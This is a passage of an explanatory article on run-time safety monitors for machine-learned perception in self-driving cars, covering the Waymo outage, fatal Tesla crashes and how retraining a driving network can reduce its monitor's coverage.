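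Even a low rate of stalls can do serious harm when the stopped cars block streets that emergency vehicles need. At 5:46 that evening, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire truck from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 pm. In January, the company told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

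### How a small rise in requests becomes a long queue

Waymo told the supervisors that about 70 people are available at any time to help its fleet. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars around the time of the outage, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). That is more than 35 cars per person, which works as long as cars rarely need help at the same time.

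An invented example shows what happens when many cars ask for remote help at once. Suppose each request takes one person 30 seconds, so 70 people can answer 140 a minute. If each of 2,500 cars asks once an hour, about 42 requests arrive per minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut then makes 400 of the cars ask every two minutes, requests rise to 235 a minute and the queue grows by 95 every minute. After ten minutes, 950 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue waits almost seven minutes for an answer.

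Stalled cars can also create further alarms by blocking each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the remote system treats each car as a separate case.

The failure of the mobile network may have made the problem worse. CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with their base when the network went down, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also reported that the power outage had disrupted the network. Adding staff would not help a car that cannot connect to them. Waymo emphasizes the backlog in its explanation, and the published figures do not show how many cars stalled for each reason.

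Remote-driving designs commonly stop the car when it loses its connection. In *Trajectory Guidance* (2024), for example, a remote operator sends the car a path to follow. If the network fails completely, the car makes an emergency stop, informs the operator and waits for the next path. This is reasonable when one car loses its signal. If a whole district loses the network, every remotely driven car there stops and cannot receive a new path.

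### Who should fix the overload

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. On this view, each car did roughly what Waymo had designed it to do, but the company had failed to plan for many cars doing it at once. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require a backup for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail.

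Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, disagrees about the remedy and thinks less human involvement would make the cars safer. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and he blames regulators for requiring one.

Waymo has moved partly towards Riggs's position. It announced updates that give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Fewer requests mean shorter queues, but remote workers also check fewer of the cars' decisions, so the change is an improvement only if the cars seldom misjudge a dark junction. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, although remote workers had confirmed an unknown number of them.

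Extra staff and fewer requests both help, but neither removes the risk of a common-cause failure, because the event that makes the cars request help can also overload the staff and cut the connection. A car therefore needs a safe fallback for when no answer comes, such as moving to the kerb after a set time. This works only if there is free space at the kerb and the car perceives it correctly.

Congestion involving Waymo cars returned during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) described proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. In November, several Waymo cars stalled when heavy rain flooded city streets,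 according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

### Two Teslas stationary on freeways

A stationary car is in far more danger on a freeway than at a city junction, where a stalled robotaxi mostly causes delay. Two Tesla drivers died in October 2025 after other vehicles hit their stationary Model 3s on freeways. At about 9:25 pm on 6 October, a truck clipped one in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida and pushed it into a second truck. Just after 3 am on 31 October, a pickup hit the other from behind in Mesa, Arizona.

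In August 2026, the news site Electrek matched these crashes to reports Tesla had filed with the US regulator. Both reports list a driver-assistance system as verified engaged and the car's speed as 0 mph (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). Tesla redacted the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area.

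The public therefore cannot know why the cars stopped, or even which driver-assistance system was on. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* says that a car may have braked for an obstacle that was not there, or that the system may have stopped it because the driver had fallen ill or asleep. The published reports do not favor either explanation.

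Whatever caused them, the crashes show that stopping in a live lane is dangerous. The stopping distances for Tesla's camera warning showed that an approaching driver needs far more room behind a stationary car than behind a moving one. If a monitor flags a possible perception error on a freeway, slowing down and leaving the lane may therefore be safer than braking to a halt.

A designer can compare the risk of stopping after an alarm with the risk of driving on. Suppose that on a freeway, driving slowly to the next exit would cause a crash in 1 case in 10,000, while stopping in the lane would cause an equally severe crash in 1 case in 1,000. Stopping would then cause ten times as much harm on average. In a car park, stopping would probably be safer, so a designer cannot use a test there to decide what the car should do on a freeway.

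### What the road standards ask for

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a flipped bit in a weight, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a detector works as built but misses a pedestrian in a padded coat. The goal of ISO 21448 is the absence of unreasonable risk from such hazards. Aniculaesei and colleagues present monitoring the operational design domain (ODD) during operation as one way to help meet that goal and demonstrate that it has been met.

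Aslam and colleagues argue that both standards assume complete requirements, which learned perception lacks. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, specifically addresses AI components in road vehicles, including safety measures during operation. Developers still have to decide which errors a monitor must catch and which recovery is safe on each road.

The United Nations rules also distinguish automation from assistance, and Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping. Under its original version, if the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car waits at least ten seconds before beginning a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which it slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. This avoids sudden braking, but the car may still stop in its lane.

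Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, where the driver remains responsible. The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving under this regulation in April 2026, and Popa reported in September that an EU-wide vote was expected in October. The authority kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot check how it judged the system's behaviour after an alarm.

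## Why a better model can make its monitor less useful

Developers of self-driving cars keep collecting data and retraining their networks. A new version that makes fewer errors can still make the car less safe if the monitor stays the same. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found such a case in simulation. Further training made a car's driving network crash less often by itself, but more often with its monitor.

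### Five stages of training and one monitor

The car drove through a city in the CARLA simulator at up to 50 km/h. A single network turned sensor data directly into driving commands, so the experiment covers perception and control together. The network learned by trial and error, and the researchers saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5. The monitor was a program without machine learning. It located objects with a LiDAR that the network did not use, estimated their relative speed from two consecutive scans, and braked if the car was too close to an object.

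Each version attempted the same 2,400 trips, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. On each trip, it first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the trip exactly with the monitor running, but allowed the monitor to brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the monitor would have seemed to prevent a crash it had not detected.

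The table compares C2 with C5, the two best versions.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 | Same, C5 | Crashes the monitor failed to prevent, C2 | Same, C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 | Same, C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.50 | 0.29 | 24% | 43% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 27% | 46% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 25% | 40% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
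| Twice both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 26% | 40% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

Without a monitor, C5 was the safest network at every level of traffic, but the car with a monitor was safest with C2. Averaged over the four levels, the monitored car crashed 0.154 times per kilometre with C2 and 0.174 times with C5. An engineer who assumed the monitor would work as well for C5 as for C2 would have predicted 0.107 for C5, 39% too low.

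The monitor still prevented many crashes for every version, and the monitored car was safer with C5 than with C1, the least trained version. The fall in the monitor's coverage between C2 and C5 is too large to be chance. The rise in the car's crash rate is less certain, because each version could crash at most 600 times at each level of traffic, so the difference between 0.120 and 0.125 could easily be chance. All five versions also came from a single training run.

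Even C5 crashed every 2 to 3.5 kilometres without the monitor, so these numbers do not apply to real cars. Terrosi and colleagues present them as proof that the effect can happen, and say that the experiment doesn't show how common it is.

The experiment also leaves out the harm a monitor can do. With twice as many vehicles, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.4% of frames for C1 to 0.8% for C5. At ten frames per second, 0.8% is an average of one false alert every 12.5 seconds, although alerts probably come in bursts. The simulated car ignored these alerts, but a real car might respond by braking hard in front of other traffic. A network could also learn bold manoeuvres that are safe only if the monitor doesn't interrupt them.

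### How fewer errors can leave more hazard

An error is unhandled if the model makes it and the monitor misses it. Its probability is:

P(unhandled error) = P(model errs) × P(monitor misses, given that the model errs)

The last term is the conditional miss rate, which equals one minus the monitor's coverage. Suppose two versions of a model each process 10,000 inputs:

| Version | Model errors | Errors the monitor catches | Errors the monitor misses | Safety gain | Residual hazard |
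|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 200 (20% of errors) | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Two | 500 (5%) | 250 | 250 (50% of errors) | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Version two makes half as many errors as version one, but its residual hazard is a quarter higher. Training removed 550 errors that the monitor would have caught and added 50 that the monitor misses.

If training had removed those 550 errors and added none, the model would err on 450 inputs and the monitor would still miss 200 of them. The miss rate would rise to 44%, but the residual hazard would stay at 0.020. Lower coverage therefore doesn't by itself make a vehicle more dangerous. On the same inputs, the residual hazard rises only if the monitor misses errors that the old version didn't make or made in a different form.

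Retraining can easily do this, because it adjusts weights that the network uses for many different inputs. An update can fix the detection of parked cars while making the network worse at detecting cyclists. According to the Terrosi paper, training can remove hazards that the monitor could not handle, or it can replace hazards that the monitor handles well with ones it can't.

A better network may make its monitor less useful because some errors, such as driving towards a stationary car in plain view, are easy both for the network to unlearn and for the monitor to catch. The errors that remain may involve a pedestrian who appears too late for braking to help. Using the monitor's alerts to train the network could make the problem worse, because the network would mainly unlearn the errors that trigger alerts. Terrosi and colleagues leave this possibility for future research.

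### A miss rate belongs to a model and its monitor together

A monitor's coverage is not a fixed property of the monitor, though engineers often quote it as if it were. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) explains why. It analyses a primary component that does the work and a checker that looks for errors in the primary's output, the same arrangement as a perception component and its monitor.

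One of their examples is a program that calculates sin *x* for positive *x*. The checker raises an alarm if the result is above 1 or clearly larger than *x*, because neither can be correct. If a fault makes the program return 1.2, the checker catches every failure, so its coverage is 100%. If a different fault makes the program return 0.3 when the answer is 0.9, the checker catches none, so its coverage is zero.

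Coverage also depends on the conditions in which the errors occur. Suppose half of a detector's images come from daytime and half from night. The detector is wrong on 1% of the daytime images and 9% of the night images, and the monitor misses 10% of the daytime errors and 50% of the night errors. The average error rate is 5% and the average miss rate is 30%, which multiply to 1.5%. But the actual share of unhandled errors is:

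0.5 × 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.09 × 0.50 = 0.023

That is 2.3%, because most errors happen at night, when the monitor is weakest. Popov and Strigini express the difference as a covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. In terms of miss rates, their result is:

P(unhandled error) = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance of the two rates

Here the covariance is 0.8 percentage points. It would be negative if the monitor were strongest where the model was weakest. Since nobody knows its sign in advance, the simple product isn't even a safe upper limit. Models that vote on the same scene have the same problem, but Popov and Strigini observe that engineers have questioned the independence of voting programs much more than that of checkers.

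The product is correct if the miss rate is measured on this model's own errors, in the mix of conditions where it will operate. Artificial errors may not be a good substitute. A stronger radiation beam can produce the same kinds of bit flip as natural radiation, only more often, so Popov and Strigini accept it for testing hardware. They see no such justification for artificial design faults, which may be nothing like real ones.

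### How many errors a test needs

Suppose a monitor has a true miss rate of *m* and a test contains *n* independent model errors. The probability that it catches all of them is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

*m* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a claim that the monitor misses at most 0.1% of errors, developers therefore need about 3,000 errors, and the monitor has to catch every one. If it misses one, they need about 4,700 in total.

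A better model makes these errors harder to collect:

| Model's error rate | Labelled inputs needed to find about 3,000 errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30,000 |
| 1% | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000,000 |

The inputs also have to be independent, so 50 successive frames with the same missed pedestrian count as little more than one error.

Developers can estimate how often errors go unhandled by measuring the model's error rate and the monitor's miss rate separately and multiplying them. With rates of 1% and 0.1%, the result is one input in 100,000. However, measuring the miss rate takes 300,000 inputs, and the same number of inputs without an unhandled error would support that limit directly. Separate measurement saves work only if the developers get the errors from somewhere else, such as a simulator or an earlier version of the model. The miss rate may then be wrong for the new version, which is why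 Terrosi and colleagues call this shortcut "illusory".

### When engineers can verify the monitor

A simple monitor may not need so much testing, because engineers can verify it in ways that don't work for a neural network. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) shows how such evidence can justify multiplying two probabilities after all. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of code, and the other is much simpler and hard-wired.

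Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex system fails when it is needed. For the simple system, Littlewood and Rushby do not use a failure rate. They use *p*_B, the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it would fail in at least one situation it could encounter. They then prove that:

P(both fail) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

The proof pessimistically assumes that an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does. Both can then fail in a given situation only if the complex system fails in it and the simple one is imperfect. Whether the simple system is imperfect doesn't change from one situation to the next, so knowing this gives no information about whether the complex system will fail in a given one. The argument doesn't work with two ordinary failure rates, because both systems tend to fail in the same difficult situations.

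This bound does not depend on which errors the complex system makes, so it falls if an update makes that system fail less often. However, the proof assumes that both probabilities are known. In practice, an assessor has to use mathematical proofs, reviews and tests to judge how likely the simple system is to be perfect. If the simple system fails even once in the final tests, it is not perfect, and the developers have to replace it.

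An assessor also has to allow for faults that affect both systems, such as a misunderstood requirement. If *C* is the probability of such a fault, and the other two probabilities assume that there is none, the bound becomes:

P(both fail) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B

Littlewood and Rushby consider 1 in 100,000 plausible for *C* and 1 in 1,000 for each of the others. The bound is then about 1.1 in 100,000, and more than 90% of it comes from the common faults. Making the complex system ten times more reliable would barely lower the bound. Littlewood and Rushby add a similar term for failures of the shared parts when a monitor shares sensors with the component it checks.

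A monitor can also follow its specification perfectly and still do harm. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover an Airbus A300 from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the main flight displays. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that engineers have to measure how reliable a monitor's rule is, rather than hold it to a standard of perfection, because the rule is a model of the outside world.

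This limits how much verification can help with perception. The monitor in the driving study was a simple LiDAR program, and it failed to prevent between 24% and 46% of crashes, depending on the network and the traffic. Removing every bug from such a program would not make its rule cover more hazards. Updating the network cannot weaken a verified LiDAR algorithm's guarantee, but it can shift the network's errors to hazards that the guarantee excludes, such as a pedestrian walking into the car's path.

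The aviation standard for run-time assurance was meant to let developers change a network without recertifying the whole vehicle. Doing so is therefore reasonable only if the monitor's rule covers every way the network can cause harm. The distance limit for a taxiing aircraft comes close to this for the hazard of leaving the pavement, but no comparably simple rule covers everything a car's perception can get wrong.

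### Training a new monitor for each model

Developers can also retrain the monitor whenever they retrain the model. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, describe a method that trains a monitor on deliberately degraded images. They tested it with a classifier that was 98% accurate on 4,110 small photographs of German speed-limit signs.

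They added haze and blur to every photograph, each at five strengths including zero. This gave 25 sets of images, one for each combination, and 102,750 images in all. They then measured the classifier's accuracy on each set and labelled the whole set with an operating mode:

| Classifier's accuracy on the set | Operating mode | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | Drive normally | 15 |
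| 40% to 70% | Limit the top speed | 7 |
| Below 40% | Hand over to a person or stop | 3 |

Vardal and colleagues trained a second neural network to predict the mode from a single image, and it was right 92% of the time. Always choosing normal driving would have been right 60% of the time, so the network clearly learned something about image quality. But they shuffled the altered images before dividing them into training and test sets. Different versions of the same photograph could therefore appear in both sets, and the test contained no new strengths of haze or blur, so results on a real road could be much worse.

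The 92% also doesn't measure how many of the classifier's errors the monitor catches. The classifier can be wrong on up to 30% of the images in a set labelled for normal driving, and a monitor that labels every image in that set correctly accepts all of those errors. Nothing in a clear photograph would lead the monitor to reject it, even when the classifier misclassifies it. The method is therefore better suited to recognizing poor conditions than individual mistakes.

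The method is useful after an update because its labels come from the performance of a particular model. Suppose retraining raises the classifier's accuracy on moderately blurred signs from 65% to 75%. The old monitor would keep limiting the car's speed in those conditions, while a new one would allow normal driving. In the wider process that Vardal and colleagues describe, developers who retrain a model also recreate its monitors and update the safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe. Their experiment covers only the creation of the first monitor, so it doesn't show how well a recreated one would work.

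No one appears to have published an independent replication of the method. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2025) proposes a different kind of learned monitor, which forecasts safety violations from a component's outputs. It is designed for developers who have little access to the component's internals or training data. Updating the component can change the pattern of its outputs, so this monitor would also need a new test.

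A better model makes fewer errors that can be used to retrain its monitor, and the retrained monitor may miss errors that the old one caught. Training the model and the monitor on the same images also risks a common-cause failure.

### What a model update should trigger

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers should assess the model and monitor together after every change to the model. Developers can do this by running the old and new versions, each with its monitor, on the same labelled inputs and recalculating safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. They should also compare the individual errors. In the worked example, the unhandled errors rose from 200 to 250. The update might have removed 20 of the old errors and added 70 new ones, and developers could use those 70 to identify the situations the monitor needs to cover.

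Developers need to rebuild some monitors before this test. A box-abstraction monitor relies on the old network's activations, and retraining can change what those activations represent. Dario and colleagues point out that monitors tied to a model's internals are already more sensitive to disturbances that affect the model. Developers also need to recalibrate the margins that enlarge a runway box, because those margins are based on the old detector's errors. A LiDAR check that uses nothing from the network can stay as it is, but developers still have to measure how many of the new version's errors it misses.

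If the new version is better alone but worse with its monitor, developers can keep the old one until they have extended the monitor. Whether they should depends on how the system will be used. In the lightest traffic, the simulated car crashed at nearly the same rate with C2 and C5, but with C5 it needed fewer than half as many successful emergency stops per kilometre (0.17 instead of 0.38), so C5 might be the better choice there. With twice as many vehicles, C5 led to 18% more crashes than C2, which fewer emergency stops would hardly justify.
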